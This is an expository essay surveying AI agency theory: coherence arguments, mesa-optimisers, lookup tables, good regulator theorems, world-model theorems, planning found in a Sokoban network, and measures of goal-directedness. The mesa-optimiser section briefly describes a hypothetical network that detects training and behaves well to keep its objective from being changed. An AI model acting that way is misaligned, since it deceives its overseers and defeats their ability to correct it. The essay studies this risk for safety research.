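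Wentworth had no numerical example to hand, but here is a simple one. Ann and Bob together hold equal numbers of Apple and Google shares. Ann always keeps 80% of her wealth in Apple and the rest in Google, while Bob does the reverse. If they are equally rich, one Apple share trades for one Google share. If earlier trades have left Ann with seven ninths of the wealth, two thirds of all the money is in Apple, and one Apple share trades for two Google shares. Their total holdings are the same, so no utility function of those holdings can explain both exchange rates.

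*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) generalises this to committees whose members each have their own utility function and can each veto any change. For any finite set of options, preferences without cycles match those of some such committee. If the preferences don't rank two options, switching in either direction would make some member worse off. Wentworth suggests that humans behave more like a committee than like a single maximiser.

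Nate Soares later persuaded him that such committees have a reason to merge. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) illustrates this with two people who share a pizza and assign these utilities to the toppings:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |

John and David share a pizza. From time to time, someone offers to replace it with a different one, and either of them can refuse. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom or anchovy, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Treating the pairs they disagree on as ties doesn't produce a utility function either. Mushroom would tie with anchovy and anchovy with pepperoni, so mushroom would have to tie with pepperoni, which they both prefer.

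David and John can do better by signing a contract in which each gives up a veto with some probability. Suppose that without the contract they end up with mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 40%. They choose the probabilities so that 10 percentage points move from mushroom to anchovy and another 10 from anchovy to pepperoni, which leaves mushroom at 20%, anchovy at 30% and pepperoni at 50%. David's average utility rises from 2.0 to 2.1, and John's from 2.1 to 2.2. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a committee will keep making such deals until no useful gaps remain in its preferences, and will then act as a single utility maximiser.

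This seems to contradict Petersen because the two arguments use different rules for gaps. Wentworth and Lorell's committee refuses every trade across a gap. Petersen's agent may accept such a trade, so if it knew both offers were coming, it could trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni without a contract. The pressure to merge therefore applies mainly to systems whose parts can block each other.

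Even for those systems, it may be weak. Wentworth and Lorell point out that members with different beliefs about future offers may not find a contract that suits them all, and that bargaining can break down. Contracts also take time and money. Most economists think real markets generally don't behave like a single maximiser. Wentworth and Lorell reply that, if so, someone could get rich by arranging the missing contracts. That may be true, but markets have had a long time to attract such people, and if the economists are right, the contracts are still missing.

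### What selection favours

Coherence arguments are one attempt at what Wentworth calls a selection theorem, a result about the properties that evolution, training or some other selection process tends to produce. Wentworth would also like a theorem that explains why evolved organisms are modular, meaning that they consist of fairly separate parts, but he thinks researchers still lack a good mathematical definition of modularity.

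*E. coli* is a simpler case. Natural selection favours bacteria that find sugar, but a bacterium can't tell from the current concentration alone whether it is swimming towards the sugar, because the reading at a given spot is the same in either direction. The readings are also very noisy at that scale, so the bacterium has to follow the trend over time. When sugar binds to the sensors on its surface, a signalling protein inside the cell carries fewer phosphate groups. If the concentration then stays constant, the number of phosphate groups drifts back to a baseline. The number therefore tracks whether the concentration is rising or falling, which gives the cell a short memory.

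Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that good performance requires this kind of memory in general. The proof treats predictions as bets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that swimming on leads to more sugar 80% of the time if the concentration has been rising and 20% of the time if it has been falling. An agent that remembers the trend can win 80% of its bets on whether it will find more sugar. If both situations are equally common, an agent that can't tell them apart wins 50% on average, however it bets, which is 37.5% below the best possible result. Any agent that wins more than 50% on average must have some memory of the trend.

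Nayebi's theorems require only good average performance, and they cover agents that act partly at random. They also show when different agents form the same abstractions. If two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests and remember only the distinctions those tests require, their memories are the same except for labelling. But selection can't force an agent to make distinctions that the tests never reward. A bacterium and a fish face different tests, so the theorem gives no reason to expect their memories to match. Having a memory also doesn't imply having a goal. The bacterium needs to track whether sugar is increasing, but it can act on that information just by switching between two tumbling rates.

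### Optimisers inside trained models

Natural selection also produced humans, who do plan. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that machine learning might similarly produce a model that is itself an optimiser, which they called a mesa-optimiser. Training searches for network weights that score well on an objective the programmers chose. The resulting network might itself search for actions or plans that score well on an objective of its own.

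The two objectives can differ because training rewards only behaviour, and only in the situations that come up. Suppose programmers train a robot to reach a depot, and every depot in training has a red door. A network that plans to reach depots and one that plans to reach red doors get identical scores. They behave differently only after training, in a town where the depot's door is blue and the bakery's is red, because the first goes to the depot and the second to the bakery. Humans are the standard precedent, since evolution selected them for reproduction, yet many use contraception. The most worrying case is a network that detects that it is in training and behaves well so that nobody changes its objective.

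Hubinger and colleagues expected training on a wide variety of tasks to favour mesa-optimisers. A network has limited room for memorised responses, whereas one search procedure can handle many situations, including new ones. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, and a search procedure can describe complicated behaviour compactly. If the tasks are narrow, though, memorised responses may be good enough, and they are much quicker to compute than a search.

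Their definition requires the network to represent its objective explicitly, which is easy to check in an ordinary chess program but hard to apply to a brain. It also counts very different search processes as optimisers, from gradient descent, which makes only small local improvements, to a system that plans years ahead.

### The giant lookup table

LessWrong's page on the *Agent-Structure Problem* defines the problem as whether systems that behave like agents must also have the internal structure of an agent, which usually includes some search procedure. The standard counterexample is a lookup table that lists the right action for every possible history. In principle, a system with such a table could behave exactly like a planner without containing any search.

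The wiki page *Behavior versus structure* explains why it matters whether a system has the structure of an agent or only behaves like one. Agent-like behaviour on some inputs may not carry over to others, but a system with the structure of an agent will behave like one in new situations too. A lookup table covering every situation would be as dangerous as a planner, but one covering only the tested situations might do nothing coherent outside them.

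A complete table would be too large to build for most interesting systems. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 words, far more than any computer could list. Someone would also have to fill in the table, and the process that worked out the right actions might itself have the structure of an agent.

*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* turns the point about size into a test for whether a program is a lookup table. A program that computes a function stays the same length however many inputs you try, while a table needs an entry for each input and output. If all the entries are different, a table for n inputs takes at least 2n × log₂(2n) bits, even with the best compression. For example, if a 10,000-bit program correctly adds a thousand zeros to the end of each of 502 suitably chosen inputs, it can't be a table, because a table would need at least 10,011 bits.

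Passing this test doesn't prove that the program computes the intended function, since it may go wrong on the 503rd input. The test also doesn't rule out mixtures of calculation and lookup. For example, a program could divide its input by ten, take the remainder, and look up the answer in a ten-row table.

Some people suspect that language models are mixtures of this kind. *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits* (2026) compares them to tables whose entries are short computations. Readers objected to the idea that a model's only memory from one step to the next is the word fragment just produced. Through attention, later steps can also use the results of earlier internal computations, so a decision can influence later output without appearing in the text.

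### Environments that keep growing

Besides size, the variety of environments can rule out a lookup table. In 2024, Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* noted that the field had no theorem or even a precise conjecture. *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured*, which builds on a 2025 paper by Richens and colleagues, proves a modest theorem. It considers a series of ever larger environments, each with more goals, and measures how fast a policy's total success grows. A lookup table has finitely many entries and takes a default action in every other case, so in the long run its success can't grow faster than that of a policy that always takes the default action.

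For example, suppose that towns of different sizes have streets in a square grid, and that each goal is to reach a particular crossing from the south-west corner. In a town with 1,000 crossings on each side, an agent that always goes north reaches at most 1,000 of the million crossings. Adding a table that covers another thousand journeys raises the maximum to 2,000. An agent that goes north until it is level with its destination, and then east, reaches every crossing in a town of any size.

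The theorem models policies as finite automata, machines that read their input one symbol at a time and move between a fixed number of internal states. If a policy's success grows faster than that of every policy that always takes the same action, its automaton must contain at least two loops that lead to different actions. The loops let the machine respond the same way to infinitely many inputs that share a pattern, which a lookup table can't do.

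This is still far from the structure of an agent. A machine that reads a binary number and reports whether it is odd or even also has two such loops, but it has no goals, search or model of the world. The theorem establishes so little structure because it assumes so little about the goals. Richens and colleagues made stronger assumptions about which goals an agent can achieve, and proved that such an agent must contain a model of its world.

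## Agents that succeed at many tasks: why they must contain a world model

A world model predicts what the environment will do next, given its state and the agent's action. In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed to have proved that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Their proof establishes much less than this, though *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) counts over 1,700 citations of their paper.

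### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a regulator whose actions combine with the state of a system to produce an outcome. They measure success by the entropy of the outcome, so the best regulator is the one whose outcome varies least. Suppose the weather would leave a greenhouse at 10, 15 or 20 degrees, and a heater can add 0, 5 or 10 degrees. A regulator that adds 10, 5 and 0 respectively always keeps the greenhouse at 20 degrees, so the entropy is zero.

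According to the theorem, the simplest regulator that achieves the lowest possible entropy always takes the same action in the same state. If in some state it chose at random between actions with different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by favouring the more common outcome. For example, if the greenhouse is at 20 degrees 70% of the time and at 25 degrees the rest, the entropy is 0.88 bits. Raising the 70% to 80% lowers it to 0.72 bits. All the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so choosing between them at random adds complexity without lowering the entropy.

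The regulator's action is then a function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby call such a function a model. They concluded that engineers must build models and that the brain must model its environment. But they acknowledged that a regulator can be optimal without being a model if it is needlessly complex.

But almost anything counts as a model in this sense. The greenhouse regulator could be a list of three heater settings, which predicts nothing about the weather. A rule that takes the same action in every state would also count. Thobani (2024) argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that this definition covers systems that use no internal model, so the theorem provides no evidence that agents need one. The measure of success is also odd, since a cooling system that held the greenhouse at freezing would score as well as the heater.

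### What a regulator has to remember

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the regulator in the proof sees the system's state directly, so a regulator that just copied its input would count as a model. If the regulator sees only some readings and must maximise expected utility, the simplest optimal regulator responds only to the probabilities those readings imply. For example, two readings that imply the same chance of frost lead to the same action. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends the original entropy version to regulators with imperfect knowledge and to partly random outcomes.

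Such a regulator behaves as if it first estimated the state and then acted on the estimate. To show that it must actually hold an estimate, Wentworth splits its information into two rounds and penalizes the use of memory. Suppose a regulator takes readings in the morning that put the chance of frost at 20%, 60% or 80%. It stores a record of them, and in the evening it decides whether to cover the plants. If covering is worthwhile whenever frost is more likely than not, one bit of memory is enough. But suppose the evening's instructions may instead concern hardier plants, which are worth covering only if the chance is above 70%. The record then also has to distinguish 60% from 80%.

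If the later decisions are varied enough, any two different sets of probabilities lead to different optimal choices in at least one of those decisions. The smallest record that still allows optimal decisions then encodes the probability of each state of the system given the morning's readings, and nothing else. A predictor needs to remember its causal state for a similar reason.

Unlike the 1970 theorem, this one constrains the regulator's internal structure. But it assumes that the regulator makes perfect decisions and stores nothing unnecessary in memory, and real brains and neural networks do neither.

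### Beliefs that an observer attributes

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) needs neither assumption, but it changes what having a model means. An observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state count as good. The agent is a good regulator if some set of good combinations exists that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

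A thermostat illustrates the theorem. Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute with the heater on and cools by one degree a minute with it off. A sensor reads "hot" at 21 degrees or more, which switches the heater off, and "cold" at 19 or less, which switches it on. In between, it reads "fine" and the heater stays as it is. If the room starts at 20 degrees with the heater on, its temperature goes to 21, 20, 19 and back to 20, and the cycle repeats. The heater is on only when the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, so the observer can interpret "heater on" as the belief that the room is at one of those temperatures. Likewise, the observer can interpret "heater off" as the belief that the room is at 20 or 21.

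These beliefs change as a careful reasoner's would. If the room is at 19 or 20 with the heater on, it will be at 20 or 21 a minute later. A reading of "hot" then implies 21, and the heater switches off and the thermostat enters the state that allows 20 or 21. A reading of "fine" implies exactly 20, but the thermostat stays in the state that allows 19 or 20, which is correct though less precise. Virgo and colleagues allow a regulator to forget such detail because it may not need it.

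They prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator in this way, with beliefs about the environment even if the agent is regulating its own body. They partly wanted to remove assumptions from one of Friston's derivations of the free energy principle, though they don't know exactly how the two results are related.

Their theorem also covers a doorstop, which has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes, however complicated the door's movements are, whereas the beliefs of a detective eliminating suspects depend on what the detective finds out. Virgo and colleagues call the doorstop's model trivial, but they don't yet have a way to measure how trivial a model is. They stress that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent, because another observer might choose a different goal, or a different set of combinations, and attribute different beliefs.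 But as with Dennett's intentional stance, the patterns that make the interpretation possible are real.

### Goals made of several steps

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) prove that if an agent succeeds at a wide enough range of tasks, anyone who can observe its choices can work out how its environment behaves. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't need explicit representations, because the world is its own best model. Many AI systems since then have been "model-free", meaning that nobody builds a world model into them. The proof applies to these systems too.

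The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* with a fixed probability, P. The agent always sees the current state, and it can eventually get from any state to any other.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either immediately, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals. "Go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher" has a depth of 2. A goal can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine by a fixed sequence of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

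The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A failure rate of δ means that, for every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest chance any agent could have. If the best agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

Given such an agent, Richens and colleagues construct an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, using nothing except the agent's choices. For n greater than 1, the error is at most

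|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.5 and n is 101, the error is at most 0.071 for an optimal agent and 0.10 for an agent with a failure rate of 0.5. Even with a failure rate of 0.9, the error is at most 0.071 if the agent can handle goals of depth 1,001. An agent that often fails can therefore still reveal an accurate model if it does reasonably well on long goals.

The theorem makes no assumptions about how the agent was built or trained. It requires competence rather than coherent preferences, which is an advantage over money-pump arguments because competence is easier to test. However, these agents pursue whatever goal someone gives them, so the theorem doesn't address whether an agent has goals of its own.

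### Reading a probability from a choice

The proof works by offering the agent two incompatible options and watching which one it takes. Suppose a robot stands in front of a stiff door that opens on 30% of pushes, and that it can always come back to the closed door and try again. Someone gives it a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways:

- Beep first, then push the door 50 times and have it open at most k times.
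- Wave first, then push the door 50 times and have it open more than k times.

The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so its only real decision is whether to beep or wave. The chances of success for different values of k are:

| k | Beep (at most k openings) | Wave (more than k openings) |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 14 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 15 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

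An optimal robot waves when k is at most 14 and beeps when k is 15 or more. It always switches at the median number of openings, which is close to 50 times the probability that the door opens. An observer who knows nothing about the door can therefore estimate that probability by dividing 15 by 50, which gives 0.30.

A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 can choose the worse option, but only if that option's chance of success is at least half that of the better one. In the table, this can happen only when k is 14 or 15. The robot therefore first beeps at 14, 15 or 16, and the observer's estimate is between 0.28 and 0.32. The theorem's limit on the error is 0.09 in this case, so the real error can be much smaller than the limit. Each push counts as two sub-goals and the initial beep or wave counts as one, so 50 pushes correspond to a depth of 101.

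The same calculation shows that an agent can succeed at these tasks without knowing about rare events. If the door opened on only 1% of pushes, it would stay shut through all 50 pushes about 60% of the time. An optimal robot would beep for every k, and the observer would estimate the probability as zero. Richens and colleagues note that agents with limited goals or imperfect success can leave rare transitions out of their models, which matters for safety because many accidents are rare transitions.

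### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem does not apply to an agent that cares only about the next step. Suppose the agent's goal is to have the door open at the next step, and every available action opens the door with the same probability. Always pushing is then optimal whether that probability is 10% or 90%, so nobody can infer the probability from the agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an optimal one-step agent never limit the possible values of any single transition probability.

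The trick with beeping and waving fails for a one-step agent because it uses the first action as a signal before the attempts begin, and a one-step agent's first action is its whole attempt. Such an agent needs to know at most which action is best, which is far less than knowing how likely each result is.

### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. They trained their agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience, then queried them with goals of different depths. The algorithm they used was simpler than the one in the proof and had weaker guarantees.

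With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those with 10,000. Each action had at most five possible results, so their average probability was at least 0.2, and an error of 0.034 is fairly small by comparison. Increasing the goal depth from 10 to 600 lowered the error from 0.066 to 0.031 for the agents with 10,000 steps, but only from 0.171 to 0.155 for those with 500. This is probably because the less experienced agents' own models of the environment were about that inaccurate.

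Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The method still worked because they did well on average, which is encouraging, since no real agent will be good at everything. But these agents planned with an explicit model built from experience. The experiment therefore shows that an outsider can recover such a model from behaviour alone, but it does not show that a model-free agent has one.

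Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent cannot be trained without learning a world model. They suggest that engineers could extract these models to check what capable but opaque agents might do. That is a long way off, because the algorithm estimates each transition separately and even this toy environment has up to 500 possible transitions.

### Random and blindfolded agents

The theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

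Randomness makes it harder to infer transition probabilities from an agent's choices. A robot that tossed a coin to decide between beeping and waving would succeed half the time for every k, at least half as often as the best robot, but its choices would reveal nothing about the door. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5 and looks at which option the agent takes more often. The estimates still become exact as the goals get longer, but the limits on their error are looser. With 50 attempts at a transition whose probability is 0.5, the limit is 0.11 instead of 0.071 for an optimal agent, and 0.18 instead of 0.09 for an agent with a failure rate of 0.4.

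The extension to hidden states applies even to an agent that can't see anything. After its first step, a blindfolded robot can do as well as any other robot by acting at random, because there is no time limit and it will sooner or later come back to the closed door and push it again. It can complete the goal without knowing that it has. But its first step is to choose between beeping and waving, and it can't choose well without knowing how likely the door is to open.

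This result also shows that the goals in the original theorem's proof test whether the agent can judge odds, but hardly test whether it can navigate its environment. As Cifuentes points out, the result for hidden states could fail if speed mattered, and it does fail if the goals are about what the agent observes instead of the true state. An agent whose observations never change can be optimal for all such goals while knowing nothing about its world.

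Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough to reveal a model, so an agent can be much less general than Richens and colleagues assumed. The original either-or goal covers all of the about 10¹⁵ possible sequences of 50 results. Each new goal has only two alternatives, such as "beep, then have the door open once" and "wave, then have it stay shut three times in a row". If the door opens 30% of the time, the first has a 0.30 chance of success and the second 0.34, so an optimal robot waves. If the door has to stay shut four times, the second chance falls to 0.24 and the robot beeps. Those two choices place the door's probability of opening between 0.28 and 0.32. For long goals, the error bound also shrinks faster than in the original theorem, roughly in proportion to (log n)/n instead of 1/√n.

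### Encoded in behaviour or used inside

Richens and colleagues accept that a model someone can recover from an agent's behaviour need not be inside the agent in any useful sense. For example, a lookup table that listed "beep" or "wave" for every goal would encode the door's probability perfectly, but it would contain no number for the probability and would never predict anything. They claim that the policy encodes a world model, but do not claim that the agent uses it to plan.

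A network's weights determine its answer to every goal, so if a network meets the theorem's conditions, its weights must contain the transition probabilities to within the stated error. An agent therefore cannot succeed at long and varied goals if its weights contain no information about how the world works. But that information may be scattered across the weights, and in any single task the network may use only the small part it needs to choose its next action.

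Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. Zhu (2026) observes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people use the term for video generators, learned simulators and predictors of an action's consequences, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model. Richens and colleagues use the term in the predictive sense. In that sense, their result is much stronger than the good regulator theorem, because the recovered model predicts what will happen after any sequence of actions.

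This result is also stronger than the classical theorems that derive an agent's beliefs from consistent choices. Those theorems can assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts purely at random, and the beliefs need not be true. Here the agent has to succeed in the actual environment, so the probabilities the algorithm recovers are correct to within the error. If the agent is only nearly optimal according to its own beliefs, the algorithm recovers those beliefs, whether or not they are true. An agent may also know more than its behaviour reveals, for example if it predicts well but plans badly, so researchers have to examine its internals to find out what it represents and uses.

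### A network that learned to play Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the level impossible. The network learned by trial and error over 250 million moves, without a built-in world model or search procedure. Each of its three layers has a memory of 32 numbers per square, and the network updates these memories in three "ticks" before every move.

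Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. They guessed that the network would represent two facts about each square:

- Whether the player will step onto the square later and, if so, from which direction.
- Whether the player will push a box off the square later and, if so, in which direction.

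They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read these facts from the 32 numbers for that square. The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board, so the network had already computed most of the prediction. When the researchers drew the decoded facts as arrows on the grid, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, although some were missing or wrong.

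The network developed several routes at once over successive ticks, some forward from a box and others backward from a target. In one level, it first represented a short route that pushed a box down into a corridor, which would have blocked the player's way to another box. Within a few ticks, the route changed to a longer one that avoided the corridor. In another level, the planned routes for two boxes led to the same target until the network redirected one of them. These revisions are the main evidence that the network evaluates its plans, but they are individual examples from hand-made levels, so they are weaker evidence than the probe results.

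To test whether the network acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They altered its memory so that the squares on the short route read "never", and marked a direction on just one square of the long route. They counted a success if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made changes of similar size using untrained probes.

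| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player takes the long route | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Same, with untrained probes | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box takes the long route | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Same, with untrained probes | 32% | 31% | 4% |

The network therefore uses the information that the probes read. Bush and colleagues marked only one square of the new route, but in the examples they show, the rest of the decoded plan changed too. The network had to find the rest of that route itself, although a sceptic could argue that the long route was the only one left once the short one was marked "never".

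Bush and colleagues also gave the network 15 extra ticks by making the player stand still for the first five moves. Over those ticks, the decoded plans became better predictions of what the network went on to do. Among 50 versions of the network from early in its training, those whose plans the probes could read well also solved more levels when given the extra time. An agent that relied only on memorised reactions to board positions would not obviously benefit from a pause in which the board doesn't change.

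Bush and colleagues decoded what the player and the boxes will do under the network's own plan. This is not a world model in the sense of Richens and colleagues, which would predict what follows from any action in any state. The way the network corrects its plans led Bush and colleagues to infer that it can predict consequences, but they have not located the part that does the predicting. They found similar signs of planning in a network with a different design, and preliminary ones in a simplified version of Pac-Man. It is still unknown whether networks in general learn to plan.

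The theorem doesn't apply to this network because it was trained on one task and can't be given a new goal. Its search seems to stay fixed on that task even when searching is pointless. When Bush and colleagues removed the player from the board, so that no box could ever move, the network still computed routes from the boxes to the targets. In some of these levels the plan later faded, and the researchers don't know why.

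## A mouse looking for cheese: defining and measuring goal-directedness

The Sokoban network plans, but its weights stopped changing when training ended. If the game were altered so that pressing left moved the player right, a person would soon adjust, while the network would presumably keep planning for the old rules. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

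The definition excludes systems that produce a good result by accident. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, by contrast, would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it.

### Moving the cheese

In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse's final position (X) matches its choice 75% of the time, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10% of the time. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The causal graph is D → X → U, where each arrow means that one variable directly influences the next.

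A clockwork toy that always rolls right would have the same graph. To tell the two apart, Kenton and colleagues give each variable a mechanism variable, which sets how it depends on the variables that influence it. The mechanism of X is the chance of slipping, the mechanism of U is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and checks whether the decision rule changes too. The chances of getting the cheese are:

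| | Go left | Go right |
|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Cheese on the right only 10% of the time | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Mouse slips 75% of the time | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Both changes | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A mouse that wants cheese switches to going left after either change alone, and goes right again after both. The toy rolls right every time. The mouse needs time to discover each change, so the experimenter has to keep each new setting for many trials, until the mouse's behaviour settles.

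The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but it cares about the ice only because slipping affects whether it gets the cheese. If the experimenter makes the cheese equally likely to appear wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice. Its response to the cheese can't serve a later goal, because nothing in the graph comes after U. That response disappears only if the mouse's choice stops affecting where it ends up. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm therefore labels D a decision and U the utility it serves.

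The procedure provably gives the right labels under certain conditions, including that agents always choose optimally and that the experimenter can set every mechanism at will. It can fail when two agents want the same thing. For example, it counts a person and a robot that share a utility function as a single agent.

The mechanism variables can also reveal incentives that don't appear in an ordinary graph. Content recommenders may push people towards extreme views because extreme views make clicks easier to predict. One proposed remedy is to reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for real clicks. In the ordinary graph, the recommender then has no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But engineers usually build such a model from data on past users. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the model's predictions would change, and the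 recommender would learn to show different content. By Kenton and colleagues' test, this dependence means that the recommender is influencing people in a goal-directed way.

### Thermostats and thermometers

If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room got cold. By this definition, the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Similarly, the process that trains a neural network is an agent, but the trained network generally isn't. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, since simple systems get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. The definition is less helpful to an engineer worried about a trained network, because a network that can't adapt to new rules may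 still pursue a goal very competently under the old ones.

The conclusion also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds the thermometer, and its readings are either correct or not. A modeller who includes all three variables finds that the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are its goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, and the goal if the modeller leaves out the readings instead. All three models are reasonable descriptions.

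### Scoring the mouse in bits

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism, so whether the mouse counts as an agent depends on whether the modeller labels some variables as mechanisms. They also want to treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better you can predict a system by assuming it noisily pursues a utility function than by assuming it chooses at random.

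To model noisy pursuit, they use the most random policy that achieves a given average utility. For a single choice, this policy takes action d in situation s with a probability proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of d in s). The number β sets how reliably the system picks the better action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always chooses the best action. The measure uses whichever β predicts the real behaviour best:

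MEG = max over β of the average of [log₂ P_β(d | s) − log₂(1/n)],

where n is the number of actions and the average is over the choices the system actually makes. If there are several decisions, their scores add up.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 90% of the time. The best-fitting model also goes towards the cheese 90% of the time, and its average log probability is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = −0.47. Random choice gives −1, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.53 bits. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits, one that always does scores 1 bit, and one that does so half the time scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, since a model with a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly.

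MacDermott and colleagues prove that the units of utility don't affect the score, and that a system always scores zero for an outcome it can't influence. They interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a system is pursuing a goal rather than choosing at random. Twenty choices by the 90% mouse provide about 10.6 bits of evidence, or odds of roughly 1,500 to 1.

That evidence applies only to the situations it came from. A mouse that always turns right out of habit would score a full bit if the cheese were always on the right, but zero if the experimenter put the cheese on a random side each time. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that measuring the score under interventions like Kenton and colleagues' may solve it.

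### When nobody knows the utility function

An engineer may suspect that a recommender is steering its users' preferences but not know in which direction. In that case, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a class of utility functions, such as all those that depend on a chosen variable. The mouse example has only three utility functions to try, because the mouse can prefer having the cheese, prefer not having it, or be indifferent.

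If the class of utility functions is broad enough to include functions of the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, for the reason Shah gave when he objected to coherence arguments. Scoring a language model on the text it outputs would therefore reveal very little. If the class is too narrow, it may leave out a goal that depends on a variable nobody measured, and a low score would then be misleading.

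One of their theorems shows that if an agent can influence next week's outcome only through tomorrow's, its score for tomorrow's outcome is at least as high as its score for next week's. An observer can therefore find evidence of a distant goal without waiting a week. But the score can't be used to tell whether the agent wants tomorrow's outcome for its own sake, whereas Kenton and colleagues' method of cutting links can in principle.

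### The agent on the cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a simulated agent in a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but the squares between the two corners are a cliff. With probability 0.3, wind blows the agent one square above where its move would have taken it.

In one experiment, they made the agent's goal easier by extending it from one square to as many as four, and scored an optimal agent each time. The scores are in nats:

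| Squares that count as the goal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the true utility function | 37.8 | 21.4 | 16.8 | 18.9 |
| Best score found in a class of utility functions | 34.3 | 32.1 | 33.6 | 35.4 |

Scores for the true utility function mostly fall as the goal gets easier, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. The best score in the class stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour better. An engineer who relied on the best-fitting goal would conclude that the agent wants something narrower than it was optimised for. With one goal square, the search over the class found a lower score than the true utility function's. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their search, which uses a small neural network, guarantees only a lower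 bound on the best score.

In the other experiment, the agent made a growing share of its moves at random. With 10% random moves, the score for the true utility function was only 2.4, while the best score found in the class was 26.1. With 50%, the scores were 0.2 and 2.9. The measure assumes that an agent makes mistakes that lose a lot of utility less often than those that lose little, but this agent was as likely to err at the edge of the cliff as anywhere else. That is probably why 10% random moves were enough to almost eliminate the score. An agent that has the goal can therefore score low if its mistakes don't fit this assumption.

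### Agents and devices

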